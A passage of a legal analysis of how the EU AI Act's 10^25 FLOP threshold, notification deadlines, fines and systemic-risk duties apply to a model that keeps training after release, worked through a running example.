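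Several of the exclusions matter more for a model that trains continually. A company that updates its model every few hours also tests each candidate, and the total excludes the compute used for that testing. It also excludes the compute used to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether the compute used to run the reward model counts. The Commission excludes only the reward model's training, and the scores contribute to the main model's capabilities, so counting it is safer.

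Some updates fail their tests, and the company goes back to the previous weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body, leaves out discarded versions and branches because information from them does not explicitly enter the final model. The Commission's general test gives the same result because a discarded update contributes nothing to the capabilities of the model in use. If the company in the example discarded one update in ten, its total would pass the threshold around day 130 instead of day 117. To claim those extra 13 days, it would need records showing whether each period of chip use went to an update it kept or one it discarded.

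Erben and colleagues also exempt operations that together make up less than 20% of the total from detailed tracking, unless the regulator asks for it. They chose 20% because it is roughly the measurement error, and they argue that thresholds distinguish between models that differ by a factor of ten. The exemption would work badly here because the 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP that the company adds after release would stay below the limit until the moment of crossing, when it reaches exactly 20% of the total. They presumably did not intend this, since their main rule counts direct updates to the weights, but a regulator who adopted the exemption would have to specify that it does not cover training after release.

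### Estimating the total

The Commission lets providers use any method and describes two. The hardware-based formula is:

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed the run achieves. One day of training in the example uses 500 × 86,400 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40, or 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. If the number of chips changes, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. This method suits a model trained in many short rounds.

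The architecture-based formula, for dense language models, is the familiar rule of thumb based on parameters (P) and training tokens (D):

C ≈ 6 · P · D

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per connection in the network for each token of training data. According to Epoch AI, the forward pass, in which the model processes the data, takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes twice as many. By this formula, the example model had trained on about 19 trillion tokens at release, and the 500 chips train it on another 41 billion a day.

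The crossing date depends on the share of peak speed that the run achieves and on the number format. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for that share. At 60% the example model would cross on day 78, and at 20% on day 234. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision. If the company switched to 8-bit training and still achieved 40% of the higher peak, the model would cross around day 59.

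The architecture-based formula is less sensitive, but it leaves out computation that grows with the length of the training texts. Erben and colleagues compare it with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and find a difference of about 6%. That is small for most purposes, but 6% of the example model's total at release equals 28 days of updates.

The two methods can also disagree. Across 23 models with both estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They therefore want providers to report both figures and the regulator to use an average, though their main text specifies the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean. If the company's second method put the total at release at 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 8.0 × 10^24, and both methods gave the same figure for later training, the geometric mean would pass the threshold on about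 day 31 and the harmonic mean on about day 38.

The Commission does not require averaging. Under paragraph 123 of the guidelines, a provider may report an estimate that it judges to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure, but it must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. A company that believed the higher of these two estimates, 1.12 × 10^25, could not report the lower, 8.0 × 10^24, because the lower figure would be wrong by 40%, which is outside the margin. It could report the higher one even if it suspected that the lower was right, because the lower is only 29% below the higher.

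For a model this close to the threshold, a 30% margin allows a very wide range of crossing dates. A reported total of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP at release could mean a true total anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. At the upper end, the model crossed the threshold before release. At the lower end, if the company overestimates its later training by the same proportion, the true total passes 10^25 on about day 368, in June 2027. The April draft was stricter about one source of error and presumed approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5%. An overall margin of 5% would put the crossing between days 89 and 148.

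Most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of compute used before release. A 30% error in 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the gap to the threshold, so measuring the daily updates precisely helps little if the original figure is rough. If the company knew its total at release exactly and could be 30% wrong only about the later training, the crossing would fall between days 90 and 167. A provider that plans to keep training a model should therefore keep good records of the pre-training run, because it may be unable to reconstruct them later.

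The margin applies to the accuracy of the estimate and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A provider whose best estimate passes 10^25 on 26 September cannot wait until it is certain that the true figure has passed it.

### When customers' conversations become training data

The compute that a provider uses to serve its customers is the hardest to classify. It ordinarily stays out of the total, because running a model is not training. But a company may train on its model's answers to customers, as Cursor does with Composer, and those answers are synthetic data that the public cannot access.

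Suppose the example model processes 10^11 tokens a day for customers. Serving requires only the forward pass, so it uses 2 × P × D, or about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day, nearly as much as the daily training. If all the serving compute counts toward the threshold, the total grows by 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP a day and the model crosses it on about day 64, in early August, instead of day 117.

Read literally, paragraph 120 supports the earlier date. When a model trains on private synthetic data, the European Commission counts the forward passes that generated it, "including discarded data". The company collects all its model's answers, keeps the useful ones and discards the rest, much like the provider that generates 100 samples and keeps 10.

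However, the Commission's reason for the rule does not apply to this case. The Commission counts all 100 samples because the provider had to generate all of them to obtain the best 10. The company in the example generated its answers because customers asked for them, and it would have used the same compute even if it had never trained on them. Recital 111 also refers to activities *intended* to enhance the model's capabilities, and most serving is not intended to do that.

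Counting all of it would also make whether a model crosses the threshold depend on its popularity. With ten times as many customers, the same model would cross after 13 days. A training threshold does not measure the number of users, though that number is relevant to systemic risk and the Commission can consider it when it designates a model.

Counting none of it also seems wrong, because the answers that enter the training data contribute to the model's capabilities, and the Commission would count them if the company had generated them in a laboratory. The most sensible approach is to count the answers the company trains on, plus any extra ones it generated only to have more to choose from. If it trains on a tenth of its traffic and generates nothing extra, the model crosses the threshold on about day 108. But a company that shows each customer one answer and secretly generates nine more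 for comparison should count all ten.

The framework of Erben and colleagues gives a similar result by different reasoning, though the result depends on how the company uses the answers. If the current version's answers are used to update that same version, as in Cursor's reinforcement learning, they count because they depend on the model's current state. If the company stores the conversations as ordinary examples for any model it may train later, they are reusable data and don't count. Answers that never enter a training step don't count in either case. The exemption for small items could exclude even the answers that would otherwise count, because all the serving since release makes up only 9% of the total at the day-64 crossing.

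The Commission has not adopted any of these refinements, so a provider that relies on one is taking a risk. A cautious company would calculate the total with and without its customer traffic and prepare for the earlier date. If the same chips both serve customers and train the model, the hardware-based formula cannot easily separate the two uses. Erben and colleagues report that current tools cannot measure a chip's utilisation for more than one process at a time. The company would therefore have to log how many tokens it serves, keeps and trains on.

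## When the provider must notify the Commission

The company in the running example releases its model on 1 June 2026, continues training it at a steady rate, and passes 10^25 FLOP on 26 September. Article 52(1) of the AI Act gives the company at most two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model passes the threshold or, if earlier, when the company knows that it will. The last day for notice could therefore be as early as 15 June or as late as 12 October, depending on how far ahead the company planned its training.

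### The two triggers in Article 52(1)

*Article 52*, on the European Commission's site, requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks are an outer limit, so a provider that has a finished compute estimate on the day its model crosses the threshold has little excuse for waiting until day fourteen.

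The first trigger for notification is crossing the threshold, whether or not the provider notices. If a company corrects its utilisation figures in November and finds that the model's total training compute passed 10^25 FLOP in September, the two-week notification period ended in October. The company could still argue that it was not at fault.

The second trigger is knowledge that the model will cross the threshold. The article does not specify whose knowledge counts, but it is presumably the provider's, since nobody else has the training plans. The notification period must start at whichever trigger comes first. If a provider could wait for the later one, knowing in advance would never make a difference.

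It is less clear what "the requirement" is. Article 52(1) refers to high-impact capabilities, and training compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. Read literally, the article would also require notice for a model that reached high-impact capabilities after 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25. In a footnote to its guidelines, the European Commission reads the article more narrowly and, for now, recognises only two triggers: crossing the compute threshold and heavily modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission's *General FAQ* mentions only the compute threshold. But its summary of Article 52 refers to "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities", which is closer to the literal reading. If light updates give a model high-impact capabilities while it is still below the threshold, the provider can rely on the footnote for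 now, with some risk that a court would disagree.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an early set of questions and answers, says that the duty to notify extends to the development phase, even though the Act generally excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, argues that this exclusion leaves a gap for powerful models that companies test but have not released. A provider has an even weaker case for using the exclusion to avoid notification once it has released a model, because under the lifecycle rule the next version on its servers belongs to a model that is already on the market.

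### What a provider can foresee

*Recital 112*, on the site of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the second trigger. Training a general-purpose model takes a lot of planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a provider can know before training ends whether the model will pass the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office anticipate new models with systemic risk and start talking to their providers. According to the recital, early notice matters most for open-source models, because compliance is harder once the weights are public.

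The recital assumes that training comes before release. If a model has been on sale since June, the provider can no longer warn the AI Office before its first release. The provider can still give notice before releasing the version that crosses the threshold. If customers download the weights, the time before that release is the last chance to deal with any risks before copies of that version spread.

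Paragraph 31 of the Commission's guidelines sets a lower standard than the Act. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it "can reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. Under the Act, it must be known that the model *will* meet the requirement.

Recital 112 supports the first change, since it describes what providers are "able to know". It gives less support to the second, because it also refers to models that "will meet" the requirements. A provider that put the chance of crossing the threshold at 40% could fairly argue in court that it did not know the model would cross. Relying on that argument would be risky, because the Commission imposes the fines.

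A transitional rule in the guidelines shows how early the Commission expects notice. Providers that were "planning on training" a model with systemic risk on 2 August 2025, the day the duties began, had to notify the Commission within two weeks of that date, even if they had not started training.

The Commission expects the provider to estimate the total compute it will use before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider should closely monitor both its actual and its expected compute use throughout the model's lifecycle. The company in the example therefore needs both a running total and a forecast of the total at the end of its planned training, and it has to revise that forecast when its plans change.

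The Act does not require providers to monitor compute, and the guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could hardly fine a provider just for failing to monitor. But a provider that crosses the threshold without noticing still breaks Article 52(1) if it misses the deadline, and without records it would struggle to show that it had not been negligent.

### Knowledge without a single planned run

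A conventional training run has a fairly clear moment of decision. In their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues list six points at which a developer learns more about a model's final compute. Infrastructure planning happens 3 to 12 months before training, architectural design 1 to 3 months before, and scaling experiments (small trial runs) 2 to 6 weeks before. The developer then commits its resources, starts training and, typically 2 to 6 months later, finishes.

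Erben and colleagues recommend that the developer give notice when it commits its resources. By then it has a final configuration and a reliable estimate, but has not yet used most of the compute. They are inconsistent about when this happens. They put it between a few days and two weeks before training in their table, suggest in their summary that developers know one to three weeks before, and refer to three or four weeks in their recommendation. All these figures are rough, because AI companies publish little about how they plan and the study relies partly on informal conversations with their employees.

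They also propose notification in stages. The provider would send a first notice when it has decided how much compute to allocate, a more detailed one when training is complete, and another when the model is final. A model in continual training may never reach the last two stages. Each new version could count as final, but a company that updates its model every few hours would then have to send a notice each time.

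Erben and colleagues warn that continuous training has no single moment of commitment. They suggest that the provider should instead notify the Commission when it commits to a training regime that it projects will exceed the threshold "within a defined time-frame". Neither they nor the guidelines specify how long this time-frame should be.

The choice of period greatly affects when a provider must notify. If the company in the example decides on 1 June to keep training at the same rate indefinitely, it will cross the threshold in 117 days. With a period of twelve months, the time limit for notifying would start immediately. With 90 days, it would start on 28 June. With no limit on the period, almost every provider that keeps training would have to notify, because training at any steady rate eventually reaches 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a model at half the threshold would have to notify today,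 even if its updates were so light that they would take nearly five years to double the model's compute.

Until the Commission sets a period, a provider has to work from its own decisions, and its approval of a training plan is probably the best evidence of what it knows. Suppose a provider approves training only until the end of August, which would bring the total to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. On that forecast, it should monitor its compute but does not need to notify the Commission, although an error of 5% would put the true total over the threshold. On 1 July, the provider extends the plan to the end of December, which raises the forecast to about 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. From that day, it knows that the model will cross the threshold unless the plan changes.

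A budget is weaker evidence, because the number of operations it buys depends on chip prices and on how well the training goes. Many budgets are also conditional. Managers might approve six months of spending but plan to stop after two if users dislike the updates. The company then does not know that the model will cross the threshold, and under the Commission's standard it would have to judge how likely the updates are to succeed.

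A company may not use all of its reserved chip time to train the model. Renting 500 chips for six months would allow the company to add up to 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than enough to cross the threshold. If it used half the chip time to serve customers or train other models, it would add only about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the threshold. Recital 112 refers to the *allocation* of compute, which suggests that a reservation counts once the company has assigned the chips to training this model.

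An extrapolated daily rate is weak evidence by itself, since a company can always stop training. But it helps when a company tries to avoid early notice by approving training one month at a time. On a strict reading of the Act, such a company would learn of the crossing only on 1 September, when it approved the month in which the crossing falls. That would be too late under the Commission's foreseeability standard, because a company that has renewed the same training every month since June can foresee that it will probably do so again.

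A company that trains a model continually is safest if it recalculates the expected total compute whenever it approves more training or adds chips, and counts the two-week notification period from the first forecast above 10^25 FLOP. If it keeps those forecasts, it can later show why it did not notify sooner.

### Counting the two weeks

*Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (Council of the European Union, 1971) sets the general rules for calculating time limits in EU law. The day of the event that starts the period does not count. A period of weeks ends at the close of the same day of the week as the event. If that day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the period runs until the end of the next working day.

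For the crossing on 26 September 2026, the two weeks end on Saturday 10 October, so the provider has until the end of Monday 12 October. For the approval on 1 July, the notice is due on Wednesday 15 July, with no extension.

| Event that starts the clock | Date in 2026 | Last day for notice |
|---|---|---|
| The company adopts an open-ended training plan at release | Monday 1 June | Monday 15 June |
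| The company approves training through December | Wednesday 1 July | Wednesday 15 July |
| The company approves September's training, having approved one month at a time | Tuesday 1 September | Tuesday 15 September |
| The total passes 10^25 FLOP | Saturday 26 September | Monday 12 October |
| The company releases the first version above the threshold | Tuesday 29 September | Tuesday 13 October |

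The last two rows correspond to the two readings that count training after release. In this example, the choice between those readings changes the deadline by one day, but the date on which the company "knew" can change it by almost four months.

A newer rule, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), changes the calculation slightly. It sets out procedures for evaluating models and fining providers, and took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page that reproduces the text. Article 12 applies the 1971 rules to time limits under the AI Act, except that periods start on the working day after the event. If a model crossed the threshold on Saturday 26 September, the two weeks would start on Monday 28 September, and the last day would still be 12 October.

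The new rule would make a difference if the total passed the threshold a day earlier, on Friday 25 September. The 1971 rules alone would require notice by Friday 9 October. Under the new rule, the period would start on the following Monday, and the provider would have until 12 October. It is not certain that the new rule applies to notification, so a careful provider would use the earlier date. Article 12 covers time limits under the whole Act, but the regulation's stated subject is evaluations and fines, and the Commission adopted it under powers limited to those two matters.

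The company would also avoid sending the notice on the evening of the deadline. Under Article 14 of the same regulation, a digital document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. A notice sent late on 12 October could therefore count as received on the 13th. The Commission can also treat a document as not received if the file does not open or if it cannot verify the electronic signature, though it must give the sender a chance to fix the problem.

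### What the notice contains

The Act requires the notice to include "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model has met the requirement. A provider that gives notice in July of a crossing in September can show only that it expects to cross, so the guidelines ask for the compute estimate that triggered the notice, which can be a forecast, and a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The provider can attach arguments that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. It submits the notice through EU SEND, the Commission's secure platform for documents.

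The provider reports the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures. In the notice due on 15 July, the company would report the total it expects by the end of December, which rounds to 1.2 × 10^25. A notice sent at the moment of crossing would give 1.0 × 10^25, which would make the model appear to be exactly at the threshold rather than above it. In the example, the total rounds to this figure from about 23 September to 25 October. The provider should therefore also state the date on which its unrounded estimate passed, or will pass, the threshold.

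Erben and colleagues would ask for considerably more, including the number and type of chips in each training phase, the expected utilisation and numerical precision, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a timeline with milestones. The AI Office could then recalculate the estimate instead of relying on the provider's figure. The range of durations would be especially useful for continual training, because it would show whether crossing the threshold depends on a firm plan or on the most ambitious scenario.

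### If training stops before the crossing

Suppose the company notifies the Commission on 15 July, then cancels the updates in mid-August because customers do not like them. Total training compute stops at about 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model never crosses the threshold.

Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines explain how to withdraw a notice, but the model's legal status seems clear enough. The presumption of high-impact capabilities applies only when the total actually exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the stricter duties start when the model meets the condition, whether or not the company has sent a notice. The company therefore never had those duties, unless the model has high-impact capabilities anyway or the Commission designates it on other grounds.

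The company should still tell the AI Office that it has stopped. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, and an uncorrected notice could put the model on it by mistake. If the company later resumes training on a scale that would take the total over the threshold, it should notify again, because it now expects a new crossing. The guidelines require a new notice in a similar situation, when the facts change after the Commission has accepted a provider's arguments.

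A provider that is unsure whether it "knows" yet should usually notify the Commission, because a late notice can lead to a fine, while an early notice that turns out to be wrong creates some paperwork and perhaps some unwanted questions. If providers are very cautious, though, the AI Office could receive many notices about models that never cross the threshold.

### If the provider misses the deadline

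If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that the provider has not notified it about, it can designate the model under Article 52(1). The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition. This is harsher than a designation based on the Annex XIII criteria, where the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

If the Commission discovered the example model in March 2027 and designated it, the company would have had the stricter duties since 26 September 2026 and would probably have been breaking them for more than five months. The model entered the stricter class when it crossed the threshold, and the designation would only confirm that. The Act lets a provider request reassessment six months after an Annex XIII designation, but it has no equivalent provision for a designation that follows a missed notice.

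The duty to notify can begin earlier than the other duties. If the company decided on 1 July to train through December, and it had not notified the Commission by 15 July, it was late from 16 July. Its duties to assess and reduce systemic risk began only on 26 September, so until then its only breach would be the missing notice.

*Article 101*, on the European Commission's site, sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of that. However, the Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response.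 The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A company that crossed the threshold because of a reasonable error in its utilisation figures might avoid a fine, particularly if it notified the Commission as soon as it found the error. One that never added up its compute would have a much weaker defence, because the Commission told providers in July 2025 to keep track of it.

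In the example, the deadline of 15 July 2026 also falls before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers. The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025. According to the guidelines, it will use fines against providers that were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026. The company would probably have been safe from a fine if it had sent its late notice on 30 July, but exposed to one if it had still not notified the Commission on 2 August.

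Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years to fine a provider for failing to notify. If the conduct is continuing, that period starts when the conduct ends, and a failure to notify arguably continues until the provider notifies. A request for information restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting any time spent in court.

### Finding training that nobody has declared

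The Commission depends heavily on providers to report their own compute. Erben and colleagues suggest checking a declared figure by comparing the hardware-based estimate with the architecture-based one, and possibly by asking cloud companies for data on the chips the provider used.

They propose that cloud companies identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, much as banks do under money-laundering rules, to help find training that a provider has not declared. Regulators could also keep a database of large chip clusters, estimate compute from benchmark results, and protect whistleblowers. Erben and colleagues caution that the AI Act may not let the authorities demand data from cloud companies or make them identify their customers.

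These methods work better for a single large run than for gradual updates. A company would need about 3,250 H100 chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at the utilisation in the example, but the updates need only 500. A cloud company could see that those 500 chips were in use without knowing that they were updating a model already trained with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Estimates from benchmark results are also far too rough to reveal the crossing, since one day of updates adds less than 0.2% to the total.

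Employees and internal records are therefore much more likely sources. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the scientific panel can also alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then use its investigative powers.

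Those powers include demanding access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure for an evaluation. The weights would show how many parameters the model has, but not how many tokens the company trained it on. The Commission would need training logs and chip records to calculate the total compute, and budgets, schedules and minutes to establish when the company knew the model would cross the threshold. It can request such documents under Article 91. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request even if it proves no other infringement.

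### The AI Office's first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. The office also asked providers of models already classified as having systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

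Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests to Euractiv and said they cover cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). 虎嗅网 reports that more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received a request, and that the Commission has not published the full list.

A request like this could expose a missed notice. On 24 August, the model in the example has had about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training. If the AI Office asked only for the current total, the company could truthfully give a figure below the threshold. If it also asked about planned training, the company would have to disclose the extension it approved on 1 July, which would show that its notice was almost six weeks late. Leaving out the extension would make the answer incomplete or misleading, and Article 101 allows a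 separate fine for that.

The Commission has since concentrated on safety incidents. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Neither these questions nor the published accounts of the August requests mention a late or missing notification.

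The same month, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders about enforcement. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build its own capacity to verify those declarations, including the ones about compute.

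## Which duties begin when a released model crosses the threshold

On 25 September 2026, the company in the running example has only the duties that every provider of a general-purpose AI model has. On 26 September, its model's training total passes 10^25 FLOP, and the duties for models with systemic risk apply as well. Under paragraph 27 of the guidelines, the European Commission expects a provider to comply with these added duties from the moment its model meets the condition, and the guidelines contain no grace period.

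For the first year, the AI Office treated companies that signed the voluntary Code of Practice as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the end of this leniency.

A company can therefore prepare only between learning that its model will cross the threshold and the crossing itself. The company that extended its training plan on 1 July has 87 days, while a company that discovers the crossing in its logs has no time to prepare.

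### The day before and the day after

*Article 53*, on the European Commission's site, lists the duties the company has had since June. The company must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content.

The first section of *Annex XI* lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, the origin of its data, the compute and time spent on training, and the energy used. For a model in continual training, some of these figures are out of date within a day. The company must also keep applying its copyright policy, identifying and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs whenever it collects new data. If a newspaper opts out in August, the company should not scrape its articles in September.

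Article 55 adds four duties once a model crosses the threshold. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also adequately protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

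The second section of *Annex XI* also starts to apply. The documentation, which already had to include evaluation results, must now also describe the evaluation strategy in detail, including its criteria, its metrics and the method for finding the model's limitations. Where applicable, the company must also describe its adversarial testing, its adaptations of the model (including fine-tuning), and how the software components around the model fit together. The description of adaptations will grow as long as the company keeps updating the model.

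| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI, section 1) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
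| Extra documentation (Annex XI, section 2) | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation | No | No | Yes |
| Systemic-risk assessment and mitigation | No | No | Yes |
| Serious-incident reporting | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

### Open-source models

The change is largest for a provider that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence. Article 53(2) exempts such a provider from both kinds of documentation, and Article 54(6) exempts it from appointing a representative in the EU. Both exemptions end when the model has systemic risk, even if the licence stays the same. The provider then needs documentation of everything it has done since pre-training, and it may never have written any.

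Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the EU market, but it doesn't address models that cross the threshold later. This model has been on the market since June. The provider could argue that it had no such duty at release and so can never acquire one. The AI Office would then have no contact in the EU for a model in the stricter class, even though Article 54(6) excludes those models from the open-source exemption. The better reading is that the provider must have a representative by the time the model crosses the threshold.

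Finding a representative may take a while. The representative has to verify that the documentation exists and that the provider has met its duties under Articles 53 and 55. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. A provider that appoints a representative on the day its model crosses the threshold, with no documentation or risk assessment, gives the representative a reason to resign immediately.

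### The Code's deadlines when release is past

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) turns the general wording of Article 55 into specific measures. Its Safety and Security chapter requires two main documents. The Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across all its models. The Model Report describes one model, the tests the company ran on it, and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The company must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

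Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must approve its Framework both no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. For a model released on 1 June, the second deadline was 18 May, when the model was still four months from the threshold. The signatory must also complete a full risk assessment and give the AI Office the Model Report before the model reaches the market. If "placing on the market" means the June release, the company missed all the pre-market deadlines before it had any reason to meet them.

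The four-week deadline still works, but oddly, a company that gives the Commission less warning gets a later deadline for its Framework. If the company notifies the Commission on 15 July, its Framework is due on 12 August, more than six weeks before the crossing. If it waits for the crossing and notifies the Commission on 12 October, the Framework is due on 9 November, when the Article 55 duties have already applied for 44 days. The Code cannot postpone those duties, because the Act imposes them.

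The other deadlines can work if "model" is read as the chapter's glossary defines it, which is a general-purpose AI model *with systemic risk* or, where the context requires it, a particular version of the model. On that definition, the company first places a "model" on the market on 29 September, when it releases the first version above the threshold. The Framework is then due by 15 September at the latest, and the risk assessment and Model Report by 29 September.

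This reading fits poorly with the Act's definition of placing on the market, which prevails if it conflicts with the Code's glossary. The Commission also treats the June and September versions as one model. But Samwald and colleagues ask for the Code to be read according to its purpose, and these dates serve that purpose better than dates nobody could meet.

Measure 7.6 supports the same dates. It requires a signatory to update its Model Report when something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, such as a change in capabilities after further training. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must complete the new assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. The measure does not strictly apply to the company in the example, which has no earlier report to update and whose September version is barely more capable than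 its August one. Still, it would be strange if a company with a report had to assess a stronger version before releasing it, but a company without one could assess it afterwards.

### What a provider can do in time

A signatory that plans for 29 September cannot wait for that version's final weights, which will exist at most a few days before release. It could run the full assessment on the 30 August version, then use quicker, automated tests to check that the results still hold for the new version. The Code allows this, since a signatory need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

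The company can also ask to delay the Model Report by up to 15 business days under Measure 7.7, which would move the deadline from 29 September to 20 October. The AI Office must consider the company to be acting in good faith, and the company must send an interim report without delay. Because the interim report has to justify why the risks are acceptable, the company gets more time to write up its assessment but very little extra time to carry it out. Small and medium-sized companies may also include less detail in the Model Report.

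Cybersecurity is probably the hardest duty to meet quickly, but the Code makes it easier for many models that cross the threshold this way. It exempts a model from its security measures if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A model just above 10^25 FLOP could well be exempt in late 2026. If a model isn't exempt, the signatory can introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable.

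Another provision reduces the assessment required for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must expect no materially different risk scenarios, and the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The reference model must either have reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have been through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company's own June release meets neither condition. A developer could use an older, stronger model of its own, but a company crossing the threshold for the first time often has no suitable reference model.

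A company that has not signed the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55(2). It has no four-week period for a Framework and no procedure for a late report, so it should have its evidence ready by 26 September. It can still use the Code as a checklist. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template based mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A company could adapt much of it in a few days, but it would still have to run the tests and decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

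### Whether the company must stop serving the model

The Act does not require a provider to suspend its service when a model crosses the threshold. Article 55 has no approval step, and a provider that is late with its assessment breaches its duties but does not automatically lose the right to offer the model.

Under *Article 93*, on the European Commission's site, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. It can also ask for measures to reduce the risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Before either step, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding. A company that is three weeks late with its assessment and can show steady progress would more likely face such a dialogue than a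 recall.

Signatories have a stricter rule. Under Measure 4.2, they proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. A signatory that has not made this determination by 26 September would, on the literal wording, have to stop both serving and training the model. The measure lists milder responses, such as tighter usage restrictions, but those are for risks the company has already examined. The measure was presumably written with unreleased models in mind, for which waiting a few more weeks would not cut off any customers.

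A company that is not ready for these duties can pause training before the model crosses the threshold. If it stops on 20 September, the total stays at about 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the model remains outside the stricter class, unless it has high-impact capabilities. Customers keep the version they have, and the company loses a few weeks of small improvements before it completes its assessment and resumes training.

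Once the model has crossed the threshold, pausing training no longer changes its class. The company could hold back the September version and keep offering the August one while it finishes the assessment, although the new duties may also apply to the August version. For a signatory, holding back the September version would reduce the risk but not fully satisfy the wording of Measure 4.2. The company would be wise to agree this plan with the AI Office in advance.

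### Keeping the assessment current

After its first Model Report, the company has to decide which later updates require a new one. Under the Code, signatories should run lighter evaluations throughout the model's lifecycle, at trigger points they can define by training compute or other measures. A trigger every 5 × 10^23 FLOP would mean an evaluation about every 29 days for the example model, close to its release schedule. A company that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor does, would test many versions together.

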